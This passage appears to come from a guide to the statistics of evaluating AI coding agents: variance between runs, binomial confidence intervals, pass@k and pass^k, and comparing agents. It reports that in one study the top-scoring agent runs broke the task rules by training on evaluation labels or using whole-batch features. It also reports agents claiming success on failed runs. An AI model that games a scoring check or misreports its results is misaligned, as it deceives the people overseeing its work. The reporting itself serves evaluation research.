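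Timing matters more when a team compares two agents. If it runs one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, a change in the service could look like a difference between the agents. Nguyen avoids this by mixing the agents' runs in a single queue, so they share the same load and time of day. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had every machine run every pairing of harness and model, so a slow machine would affect all the pairings.

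Repeated runs don't test the effect of anything the team holds fixed. Twenty runs from the same ambiguous bug report show how the agent handles that wording, but not how it would handle a clearer one. If the agent misreads the report the same way every time, as in Mehta's runs, more runs will only confirm the failure.

### How much scores vary

In February 2026, Bjarnason and colleagues published results from 60,000 runs covering 12 configurations (three models, each with two harnesses and two temperature settings). They ran the full benchmark ten times with each configuration, and the gap between a configuration's best and worst overall scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Someone who ran the benchmark only once could have reported either the best or the worst score, so an apparent improvement of 2 or 3 points may be chance.

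Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation between runs. In all six comparisons, the standard deviation was at least as large at temperature zero as at the model's usual setting. The increases may be due to chance, since estimates from ten runs are rough. The runs did stay identical for longer at temperature zero. For DeepSWE-preview, half of the pairs of runs had diverged by the 56th token, compared with the 5th at the usual temperature.

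With one harness, setting the temperature to zero lowered the share of tasks DeepSWE-preview solved from 31.4% at its usual temperature to 20.4%. Devstral-2 scored about the same at both settings (63.5% and 63.8%). A team that sets the temperature to zero to make its runs repeatable may be testing a weaker agent than the one it plans to use.

All three models are weaker than today's best. A stronger agent may vary less on the same tasks, simply because a task it always solves adds no variation. On harder tasks, though, current models still vary a great deal. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each of their 100 tasks in October 2026, with partial credit for incomplete work. The models' overall scores were quite stable, with 95% intervals for run-to-run variation of between ±0.4 and ±1.9 points. Their scores on individual tasks were not:

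| Model | Interval for overall score | Average standard deviation within a task | Tasks with full credit in some runs but not all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ±1.9 points | 13.6 points | 38 of 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | ±1.5 points | 7.3 points | 21 of 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | ±0.4 points | 16.9 points | 24 of 100 |

Fable 5.1 was the least consistent of the seven on individual tasks but had the steadiest overall score, because its good and bad runs cancelled out. Some of that steadiness must be luck, because an interval of about ±1.5 would have been typical with so much variation within tasks.

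*AgentLens* (2026) shows the same contrast. Across five repeats with the model GLM-5.1, quality scores had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But of the 32 scenarios, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others. Nguyen's much smaller model was more predictable, mostly because it failed so often. In eight runs on each of 128 tasks, it never solved 83, always solved 10, and only sometimes solved the other 35.

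Such differences average out less on benchmarks with fewer tasks. *Accelerate Bench* has 32 tasks, and its score is the average share of running time that the agent saves. Across three runs each, the standard deviation was 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview, although three runs give only a rough estimate. Some of this variation comes from the timing itself, since timing the same finished programs again moved a score by about 1.5 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that a single run can't rank agents that are a few points apart.

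### 312 attempts at one task

The flight-delay study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, published in September 2026, gives the most detailed picture of a single task. It tested three harnesses with each of two models, running each of the six combinations 52 times, for a total of 312 runs.

Each run started with a working prediction program. The agent could test up to 40 changes using 100,000 labelled flights from 2006, and then left its best version as the final program. The researchers scored that version on another million flights from 2006, which no agent had seen. The starting program scored 0.7148, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

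Scores varied more between runs of the same pairing than between the pairings' averages. Almost all of the variation between runs came from the agents' programs. When the researchers retrained and rescored some of those programs, the scores changed by only about 0.0002.

Even a clear improvement was hard to see in single runs. In a follow-up, the researchers ran the same three harnesses with GLM-5.3, a larger version of one of the models. The average score rose by 0.0091, far more than chance could explain over about 150 runs of each model. Yet when the researchers compared one run of each, the smaller model scored higher 28% of the time.

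#### The highest scores broke the rules

Ten of the 312 runs produced programs that broke the task's rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Five trained on labelled flights meant only for evaluation. The other five calculated some inputs from the whole batch of flights they were scoring, so each prediction depended on the other flights in the batch. Excluding these ten runs lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the gap between the pairings' averages.

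Isolation worked, since no agent saw the hidden flights. The agents broke the rules with data they were allowed to open. Some of the high scores may reflect better predictions, because the programs trained on the evaluation flights had learned from more recent data. The task still did not allow this training, and a checker that looked only at the score would have passed those programs.

The researchers found the violations by tracing how each program used its data and then reading every suspicious case. This method finds only the kinds of violation that someone has thought to look for. Where possible, they recommend preventing violations outright, for example by giving the agent its score but not the labels.

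#### Choosing a program and ranking agents

The researchers calculated the effect of making three attempts, rejecting any that broke the rules, and keeping the one with the best score on the evaluation flights. Compared with a single attempt, this raised the median score on the hidden flights by 0.0081 (95% interval 0.0063 to 0.0098). Ten attempts raised it by 0.0136. With three attempts, the chance of getting at least one program that followed the rules was more than 99.8%. Most of the benefit came from avoiding bad runs. Going from one attempt to ten raised the score at the 5th percentile by 0.0240, but at the 95th by only 0.0076.

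Ranking the harnesses would take far more runs than choosing a program. By a standard power calculation, telling apart two harnesses that use the same model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, because the difference between their averages is smaller than the variation between runs. A team choosing a program only has to recognise the best of the few it has, and here the evaluation score put programs in almost the same order as the hidden score.

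The researchers devised this selection rule after they had scored the runs, so it has not been tested separately. The rule also changes what a team is testing, because the success rate of single runs doesn't describe what the team will get if it plans to keep the best of three attempts.

#### A third of the gain survived

The researchers then retrained the programs and tested them on a million flights from 2007. The 446 programs that followed the rules, including those from the larger model, had beaten the starting program by an average of 0.0280 on the 2006 flights, but their average gain on the 2007 flights was 0.0092, about a third as much. None had scored below the starting program on the 2006 flights, but 33 did on the 2007 flights.

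The starting program did slightly better on 2007 flights than on 2006 flights, so the later year was not simply harder. The agents' changes seem to have suited 2006 specifically, although the researchers did not test why. Runs of the same pairing still differed more (standard deviation 0.0060) than the pairings did (a gap of 0.0021). Keeping the best of three attempts still helped, but by only 0.0022. Within a pairing, the programs that did best on 2006 flights were often not the best on 2007 flights (rank correlation 0.38).

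## Confidence intervals for one task

The team in the import example counted 17 passes in 20 runs. To compute a confidence interval for the success rate from that count, it needs a statistical model of how the count arises.

### The binomial model

The standard model assumes that the team fixed the number of runs, n, in advance, that every run passes with the same probability p, and that the runs are independent. The number of passes then follows the binomial distribution:

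P(k passes) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs pass. For an agent with a true pass rate of 85%, the chance of exactly 17 passes in 20 runs is 1,140 × 0.85¹⁷ × 0.15³, or 24%. The share of runs that pass has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 8.0 percentage points here.

Runs that affect each other, for example through leftover notes or code, are not independent. If the results of any two of the n runs have a correlation of r, the variance of the observed share of successes is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if the runs were independent. With 20 runs, a correlation of only 0.1 multiplies the variance by 2.9, so the estimate is about as precise as one from seven independent runs.

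Shared conditions can have the same effect even when runs are perfectly isolated. Suppose an agent passes 95% of runs on days when the model service is fast and 75% on days when it is slow, and half of all days are slow. Its long-run rate is 85%. If the team does each of its 20 runs on a different, randomly chosen day, the binomial model holds with p = 0.85. If it does all 20 on the same randomly chosen day, the binomial model holds only with that day's rate, 0.95 or 0.75. The observed share of passes then has a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points around the long-run rate, compared with 8.0 when the runs are on different days.

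If the agent changes partway through, there is no single p to estimate. Suppose the harness updates after ten of twenty runs and the success rate drops from 95% to 75%. The number of successes varies slightly less than the binomial model predicts, so the interval is still fair for the average of 85%, but neither version of the agent has that success rate.

A flaky checker can give the same patch different results. Ding and colleagues found one patch, officially a failure, that passed one test run after failing all the others. If such errors affect each of the agent's runs independently, the number of passes is still binomial, but p is the chance of passing the flaky checker rather than of solving the task.

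Stopping as soon as the success count looks good breaks the assumption that the number of runs, n, was fixed in advance. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that several answers to one question are not independent draws, so pooling runs from several tasks breaks the independence assumption.

### Four intervals for 17 of 20

The textbook interval approximates the binomial distribution with a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. If p̂ is the observed share of passes, the 95% interval is:

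p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 17 of 20, this is 0.85 ± 0.156, or 0.694 to 1.006. The upper limit is impossible because a success rate can't exceed 1. Cutting it off at 1 would not fix the method, which estimates the error from the observed success rate. If all 20 runs pass, the estimated error is zero and the interval runs from 1 to 1, even though 20 passes don't prove that the agent never fails.

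Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show both problems with real results in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation. Their example is a 20-question benchmark in which a model spells out words with 26 tools, one for each letter. Some normal intervals extended beyond 100%, and others had no width. Scores at or near 0% or 100% cause these problems and are common when a team tests a single task. In Mehta's runs, each model passed either all five attempts or none on most tasks.

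Wilson's interval, from 1927, also uses the normal approximation, but computes the error separately for each candidate value of p. It keeps every p for which the observed share is no more than 1.96 standard deviations away:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 0.64, for example, the standard deviation is 0.107, and the observed 0.85 is almost exactly 1.96 of these above p, so 0.64 is the lower limit. At the upper limit, 0.948, the standard deviation is only 0.050, which is why the interval extends less far above 0.85 than below it. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and solving it gives both limits at once. With z = 1.96, they are:

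[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 17 of 20, this gives 0.794 ± 0.154, or 0.640 to 0.948. The centre is lower than the observed share of 0.85 because the formula pulls it towards one half, about as much as adding two passes and two failures would. In *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, Agresti and Coull (1998) propose a shortcut that adds those four results to the count and then uses the textbook formula, which gives 0.629 to 0.954.

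The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. For 17 passes in 20 trials, the lower limit is the pass rate p at which 17 or more passes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the p at which 17 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. These limits are 0.621 and 0.968.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the team believed about p before the runs. A uniform prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Multiplying this prior by the binomial probability of the result gives a distribution proportional to p¹⁷(1 − p)³, which statisticians call Beta(18, 4). The middle 95% of that distribution runs from 0.637 to 0.946. Unlike the other methods, this one also gives probabilities for the success rate itself. Under this prior, there is a 15% probability that the agent's success rate is above 90%.

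| Method | 95% interval for 17 of 20 |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.694 to 1.006 |
| Wilson | 0.640 to 0.948 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.621 to 0.968 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.637 to 0.946 |

A different prior would change the result a little. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice for a team that doesn't want to favour any particular rate, puts more weight near 0 and 1. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) lists the resulting interval in its tables as 0.651 to 0.956.

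### How often each interval contains the true rate

The coverage of an interval is the share of experiments in which it contains the true rate, p. With only 20 runs, it is easy to calculate by computing the interval for each possible count of passes and adding up the probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain p.

| True success rate | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
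|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 81.9% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| 95% | 63.9% | 92.5% | 98.4% | 92.5% |

For an agent with a true success rate of 95%, the normal interval from 20 runs misses that rate more than a third of the time, almost always because all 20 runs passed and the interval has zero width. The other methods can't achieve exactly 95% coverage either, because 20 runs have only 21 possible pass counts.

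Agresti and Coull averaged the coverage over all true rates from 0 to 1:

| Runs | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

Bowyer and colleagues got nearly the same result by simulation 27 years later, with normal intervals covering the true rate 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. They also tested the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results thousands of times to see how much the average varies. It did badly too, which makes sense because if all 20 observed results are passes, every resample is all passes and the average doesn't vary.

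Their main simulation favours the Bayesian interval, because it draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes. They therefore repeated it with other distributions, including one centred on 83%, close to the rate in the import example. The Bayesian intervals were then wider than necessary in small samples, but the excess shrank quickly as the sample size grew.

The normal interval's coverage can fall as runs are added. Brown and colleagues calculated that for a true rate of 50%, coverage is about 95% with 17 runs but 91.9% with 40. For a true rate of 0.5%, or equally 99.5%, it drops from 94.5% with 591 runs to 79.2% with 592. This happens because at 592 runs the interval for a single failure becomes just too narrow to include 99.5%, and an agent with that success rate often fails exactly once. Textbooks often allow the normal interval once the expected numbers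 of passes and failures both reach five or ten, but Brown and colleagues show that coverage can be poor even then.

Miller recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with many independent questions whose scores have finite variance. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works well with thousands of questions. They decline to name a minimum because it would depend on the case, and they argue that the better methods are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples. A team with 20 pass-or-fail runs therefore has no reason to use the normal approximation.

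Miller's approach is still useful for results that aren't pass or fail, where the binomial methods don't apply. In the flight-delay study, the scores within a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107 over 52 runs. Dividing by √52 gives a standard error of 0.0015, which makes the interval about ±0.003 around the pairing's average score.

The choice between Wilson and Clopper-Pearson depends on whether guaranteed coverage matters more than a narrower interval. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for 40 runs or fewer. Wilson has no such guarantee, and its coverage is least reliable when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. With 100 runs and a true rate of 99.8%, its coverage drops to 83.8%. Wilson is a good default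 for an agent that sometimes fails, while Clopper-Pearson is safer for one that almost never does. The team should choose a method before the runs, since the lower limit for 17 successes in 20 runs differs by up to three percentage points among these methods.

None of the methods can make up for a small number of runs. If the share of passes stayed at 85%, the Wilson interval would narrow as follows:

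| Passes | Wilson interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 64.0% to 94.8% | 31 points |
| 68 of 80 | 75.6% to 91.2% | 16 points |
| 170 of 200 | 79.4% to 89.3% | 10 points |
| 1,700 of 2,000 | 83.4% to 86.5% | 3 points |

Halving the width takes about four times as many runs.

### Intervals for false claims

The same methods apply to the agent's claims of success. In the import example, 2 of the agent's 19 success claims were false, or 10.5%. The Wilson interval is 0.029 to 0.314, so the data are compatible with a false-claim rate anywhere from one in 34 to nearly one in three. The normal interval is −0.033 to 0.243. Its lower limit is impossible because a rate can't be negative, and its upper limit is seven percentage points below Wilson's.

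The sample size here is 19, the number of success claims, which excludes the run in which the agent admitted failure. The team can't fix this number in advance because it depends on how often the agent claims success. If an agent rarely does, the team will need many more runs to get an equally precise estimate.

Only three runs failed, and the agent reported two of them as successes. The Wilson interval for the share of failures reported as successes is 21% to 94%, which rules out very little. This share is harder to measure for better agents because they fail less often. An agent that fails 15% of the time would need about 200 runs to produce 30 failures.

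### When every run passes

Suppose that all 20 runs had passed. The team would mainly want to know how low the true success rate could still be, so it needs only a lower limit. An agent with success rate p passes n independent runs in a row with probability pⁿ. The 95% lower limit is the p at which this probability is 5%:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20, this gives 0.861. An agent that fails 13.9% of the time would still pass all 20 runs one time in 20, so a perfect record supports only the conclusion that p is above 0.861. (This one-sided limit puts the whole 5% at the lower end. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval puts 2.5% at each end, and its lower limit is 0.832.)

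The upper limit on the failure rate, f = 1 − p, can be estimated without a calculator as 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for judging reports of operations without complications. They state it for more than 30 cases. With 20 runs, it gives 15% instead of 13.9%, so it is slightly conservative.

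The exact formula also gives the 4.95% limit for Ding and colleagues' 59 patches and the limit of about 8% for the 36 *Truthgate* runs in which the agent never hid a failure.

The formula also shows how many runs a team needs to support a given success rate. With no failures, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln p. If the team's plan allows one failure, the requirement rises by more than half:

| Success rate to support with 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
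|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Engineers use the same calculation for hardware. In the documentation for the Python package `reliability`, the number of LEDs that must survive a test to show 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence is also 2,995. If each run of an agent takes an hour, 2,995 runs would take about four months one after another, or require a large budget to run in parallel.

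An agent that exceeds the 99% target may still fail such a test. If its true success rate is 99.5%, it has only a 22% chance of passing 299 runs in a row.

A Bayesian analysis of a perfect record depends heavily on the prior, even among priors meant to be neutral. After 20 passes in 20 runs, a uniform prior gives a 95% probability that p is above 0.867, while the Jeffreys prior puts that limit at 0.910. The corresponding upper limits on the failure rate are 13.3% and 9.0%.

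*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* raises this objection to neutral priors and argues for informative priors, which build in what is already known. A team that had tested the same agent on many similar bugs would have such knowledge. But with so little data, the prior largely determines the answer, and a team that wants to adopt the agent may choose an optimistic prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer uniform priors, so that the results determine the error bars. A team that uses an informative prior can record it in its plan and report the 0.861 limit alongside the Bayesian result.

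### What 95% means

The 95% applies to the method of computing intervals, not to any one interval. The interval from 0.640 to 0.948 therefore does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the agent's success rate lies between those two numbers. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this misreading among the common errors. Suppose the true rate is 85% and another team sees 13 passes in its 20 runs. Its Wilson interval is 0.433 to 0.819, which misses the true rate, and the team cannot tell this from its data.

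A Bayesian interval can be read as giving the probability that the true success rate lies within it, but it requires a prior. For 17 successes in 20 trials, the Bayesian interval under a uniform prior is almost identical to the confidence interval. Reading the confidence interval the same way therefore does little harm if the team really considered every success rate equally likely beforehand, but few teams do. If the agent's success rate had already been above 90% on most of 50 similar bugs, the team should give more weight to the upper part of the interval.

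The 95% interval doesn't have a 95% chance of containing the next batch's pass rate either. Greenland and colleagues calculate that under ideal conditions, a second study's estimate falls inside the first study's 95% interval 83% of the time, because both estimates vary. In the import example, if the agent's true pass rate is 85%, another 20 runs have about an 82% chance of producing a pass rate inside the interval of 0.640 to 0.948. A second batch with 19 or 20 passes would fall outside that interval without contradicting the first batch.

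How well a success rate fits the data changes gradually near the interval's limits. A rate of 65% is inside the interval, but it fits 17 passes much less well than 85% does, and only slightly better than 63%, which is outside. Rates outside the interval are not ruled out, because the calculation assumes the binomial model holds. If all 20 runs took place on one of the fast days described above, the agent's long-run rate could easily be below 64%.

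## Success rates over many tasks

The 20 runs, 17 of which passed, were all on one bug. To decide whether to give the agent the whole backlog, the team needs to know how often it succeeds on bugs in general. Suppose the team collects 50 bugs, builds and tests a checker for each, and runs the agent ten times on every bug. Of the 500 runs, 300 pass, so the mean success rate is 0.60.

Treating the 500 runs as repeated trials of one task gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 0.022, and a 95% interval of about 56% to 64%. This interval is much too narrow for a claim about bugs in general, because ten runs on one bug mainly measure the agent's success rate on that bug and provide very little evidence about its success on others.

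### Why 500 runs are not 500 observations

In the extreme case, the agent always solves 30 of the bugs and never solves the other 20. The nine runs after the first on each bug then add no information, so the team effectively has 50 observations. Mehta's all-or-nothing results suggest that real agents can come fairly close to this.

The general case involves two variances. Each task has its own success rate, and the between-task variance, B, measures how much those rates differ. A single run on a task with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), and the average of this over the tasks is the within-task variance, W. With K runs per task, the noise in each task's observed rate shrinks to W/K. Averaging over N independently chosen tasks divides both parts by N:

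variance of the mean = (B + W/K) / N

More runs per task reduce only the second part. They make the estimated success rate on the chosen tasks more precise but add no information about tasks the team didn't choose. Miller derives the formula for language-model evaluations in general, treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger set.

The intraclass correlation, B/(B + W), is the share of total variance that lies between tasks. For pass-or-fail results, B + W equals the mean times one minus the mean, which is 0.24 here. With an intraclass correlation of 0.6, B is 0.144 and W is 0.096.

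| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 500 runs treated as independent | 0.022 | 56% to 64% |
| 50 tasks, one run each | 0.069 | 46% to 74% |
| 50 tasks, ten runs each | 0.055 | 49% to 71% |
| 50 tasks, endless runs each | 0.054 | 49% to 71% |

The formula for correlated runs in the previous section gives the same answer. The variance is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4 times what it would be for independent runs, so the 500 runs provide about as much information as 78 independent ones.

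An intraclass correlation of 0.6 is realistic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. The paper also recommends the intraclass correlation as a measure of an agent's consistency, but it also depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. For example, an agent that has a 95% chance of solving each task is very consistent, but its intraclass correlation is zero because no task is harder than another.

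The team can get the right standard error without knowing B and W by computing the pass rate for each task, taking the standard deviation of the 50 rates (0.39 in the example) and dividing by √50. The naive formula is easy to use by mistake. Mustahsan and colleagues give it as the standard error for repeated runs, then give the correct variance later in the same paper.

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The naive standard error was 0.025, while the correct one was 0.073. The naive standard error kept shrinking as they added runs, even though the number of tasks stayed the same.

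### These tasks or tasks like them

A team may care only about the tasks it has, such as when it reruns the same 50 bugs after every harness update to see whether the agent has got worse at them. The bugs are then not a sample from a larger set of tasks, so B drops out and the variance is W/(N × K). The standard error is 0.014 and the interval is 57% to 63%. More runs would keep reducing the standard error toward zero.

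Based on the 500 runs, the agent's success rate on these 50 bugs is probably between 57% and 63%, and its rate on similar bugs is probably between 49% and 71%. The naive interval is too wide for the first rate and too narrow for the second.

The errors are of a similar size in real data. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 programming puzzles five times with each of two prompts. For the typical model, the naive interval was about half the correct width for the success rate on new puzzles and about twice the correct width for the rate on those 99. In simulations based on three of the models, the naive interval contained the success rate for new puzzles only 60% to 72% of the time. An interval from a bootstrap that resampled puzzles, and then runs within each puzzle, contained it about 95% of the time.

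A claim about "bugs like these" also assumes that the team drew its bugs independently from the population of bugs it wants to know about, which teams rarely do. Bugs that are easy to write a checker for may also be easy to fix. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more runs can't correct an unrepresentative selection.

Tasks can also be related. If 20 of the 50 bugs come from one badly documented project, the agent may fail most of them for the same reason. Miller recommends clustered standard errors in such cases. The calculation sums the deviations from the overall mean within each cluster, squares each sum, adds the squares, takes the square root, and divides by the number of tasks. When related tasks succeed and fail together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows.

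On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each text passage, Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On another reading benchmark, it added only 10%. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), where agents program inside a game engine, tasks set in the same game world were uncorrelated, so accounting for clustering made almost no difference. Checking for this effect is easy, but the method is unreliable with only a few clusters.

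### More tasks or more runs

If the team can afford 500 runs, the way it spreads them over tasks matters a great deal for a claim about bugs in general:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0.121 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.040 |
| 250 | 2 | 0.028 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.022 |

Going by the table, the team should run as many tasks as possible once each. But a new task needs a checker, which somebody has to write and test. Zhou and colleagues add this cost to the calculation and find that the best number of runs per task is:

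K = √((W/B) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run))

If adding a new bug with a sound checker takes as many resources as 100 runs, the best number of runs per bug (K) in the example is about 8, so ten runs on each of 50 bugs is a sensible design.

The team still needs some repetition, because with a single run per task it can't separate B from W, and without W it can't compute the interval for its own 50 bugs. Zhou and colleagues suggest a pilot of two or three runs per task. In their data, unlimited runs per task would have narrowed the interval for new puzzles by 14% for the typical model and by 23% at most. Their models wrote each program in one go at a low temperature, so agents on long tasks may gain more from repetition.

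Lowering the temperature to remove the within-task variance W can backfire. Miller gives an example in which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. If a temperature of zero turns every rate above one half into 1 and every other rate into 0, W falls to 0 but B rises to 1/4. The total is still 1/4, but repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it.

### pass@k and pass^k

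The mean success rate describes a single attempt. Two other measures describe several attempts at the same task: pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs passes, and pass^k is the probability that all k pass. For a task with success rate p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

pass@k matters to someone who can tell which run passed, usually with a checker. pass^k matters when an agent repeats the same job unattended, such as a nightly update.

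Suppose 8 of 10 runs on a task pass and the team wants pass^5. The obvious estimate is 0.8⁵, or 0.328, and the online explainer *Pass@k vs Pass^k* gives this formula. On average, it is too high. The unbiased estimators count sets of k different runs. With c passes in n runs, they are:

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent passes eight of ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain only passes. The estimated probability that five runs all pass is therefore 56/252, or 0.222. Calculating 0.8⁵ instead treats the five runs as drawn with replacement, so the same pass can count more than once.

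An agent with a true success rate of 0.8 has a pass^5 of 0.328. If the team repeated its ten-run experiment many times with that agent, the unbiased estimates would average 0.328 and the simple ones 0.406. Any single estimate would have a standard deviation of almost 0.3 by either method. For one task, the Wilson interval for p, with both limits raised to the fifth power, is more informative. With 8 passes in 10, the interval for p is 0.49 to 0.94, which gives 0.03 to 0.75 for pass^5. Averaging over 50 such tasks largely cancels the random errors but does not remove the bias of the simple formula.

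In these formulas, n is the number of runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against using the number of test cases in one submission instead, because test cases are not independent attempts.

The unbiased estimators need at least k runs per task, and the one for pass^k is zero whenever fewer than k runs pass. That estimator therefore hardly distinguishes between models on difficult tasks. For this reason, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, uses the simple formula. This is defensible for ranking models with equal numbers of runs, but the values it gives are too high.

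If k is larger than the number of runs, the team has to assume something about how success rates vary between tasks. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fit a flexible curve to the distribution of success rates and calculate the measures from it. When they estimated pass^60 on reasoning benchmarks from ten runs per task, their average error was 4.9 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the simple formula. They still recommend the unbiased estimators when there are enough runs.

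#### Same mean, different consistency

A benchmark's pass^k is the average of the values for its tasks. Raising the overall mean to the power k gives something else, as two hypothetical agents with a mean of 0.5 show:

| | Succeeds half the time on every task | Always solves half the tasks, never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| pass@5 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| pass^5 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

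Retrying helps the first agent a great deal but doesn't help the second. Users can learn which tasks to give the second agent, but they have to check every result from the first.

Real agents fall in between. In the runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview with one harness had a mean success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^5 would have been 0.5%. Devstral-2 with the other harness had a mean of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

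Both hypothetical agents have a 0.5⁵ chance, or about 3%, of fixing five randomly chosen bugs, because each bug is a separate draw from the tasks. A pass^5 of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean an even chance of fixing five different bugs.

Reports should state which of these measures a score represents, but many don't make this clear. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for details such as whether a score came from one run, an average of several or the best of several. Only two of the twelve papers fully disclosed these settings.

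### Comparing two agents

Suppose a second agent attempts the same 50 bugs, ten times each, and averages 0.70. If the team treats the two results as separate experiments with the same variances, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.055, or 0.078. The 10-point lead then has an interval from −5 to 25 points.

Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of bugs, which affected both agents alike. A paired analysis removes the shared part by subtracting one agent's pass rate from the other's on each bug and then analysing the 50 differences. If r is the correlation between the agents' true success rates across tasks, the variance of the mean difference is:

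(2B(1 − r) + 2W/K) / N

With r = 0.8, which means the agents mostly struggle with the same bugs, the standard error is 0.039 and the interval runs from 2 to 18 points. The same data now show that the second agent is better. In *OpenGameEval*, which ran 13 models 16 times on each task, an unpaired comparison could not have distinguished any two models, because it would have needed a gap of 18.3 points.

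For a claim about these 50 bugs only, the standard error of the difference is 0.020 and the interval is 6 to 14 points. Pairing does not change this standard error because the choice of bugs no longer contributes uncertainty.

If each agent has run only once per task, two agents can be compared with McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend. The test uses only the tasks that one agent solves and the other fails. Suppose the second agent fixes 9 bugs that the first doesn't, and the first fixes 4 that the second doesn't. The test statistic is (|9 − 4| − 1)² / (9 + 4), or 1.2, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

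A higher mean success rate can hide declines on individual tasks, so it is useful to look at the per-task differences too. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on 104 banking-support tasks. The mean success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but the observed rate fell on 28 of the tasks. Some of those declines must be due to chance, since each rate came from a limited number of runs, but a team that depends on one of those tasks would want to run it again before switching to the further-trained model.

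### How large a difference the runs can detect

The power of a comparison is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks needed to detect a difference d is:

N = 7.85 × (2B(1 − r) + 2W/K) / d²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. (Miller works through an example that needs 969 tasks to detect 3 points. The variance in that example should be 1/12 instead of 1/9, which reduces the number to 727.)

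With the variances of the two agents above, the smallest differences detectable with 80% power are:

| Runs per task | With 50 tasks | With 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 6.3 points |
| 10 | 11 points | 3.5 points |
| Endless | 9.5 points | 3.0 points |

Repeating trials helps more when comparing two agents on the same tasks than when measuring a single agent, because pairing has already removed most of the between-task variance. The benefit is still limited by how much the difference between the two agents' success rates varies from task to task.

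Bjarnason and colleagues reach numbers that look more encouraging. They estimate that detecting a 2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs per task for each agent, and a 1-point difference about 36. Over all 500 tasks, that is 4,500 and 18,000 runs per agent. Their formula for the number of complete passes through the benchmark is:

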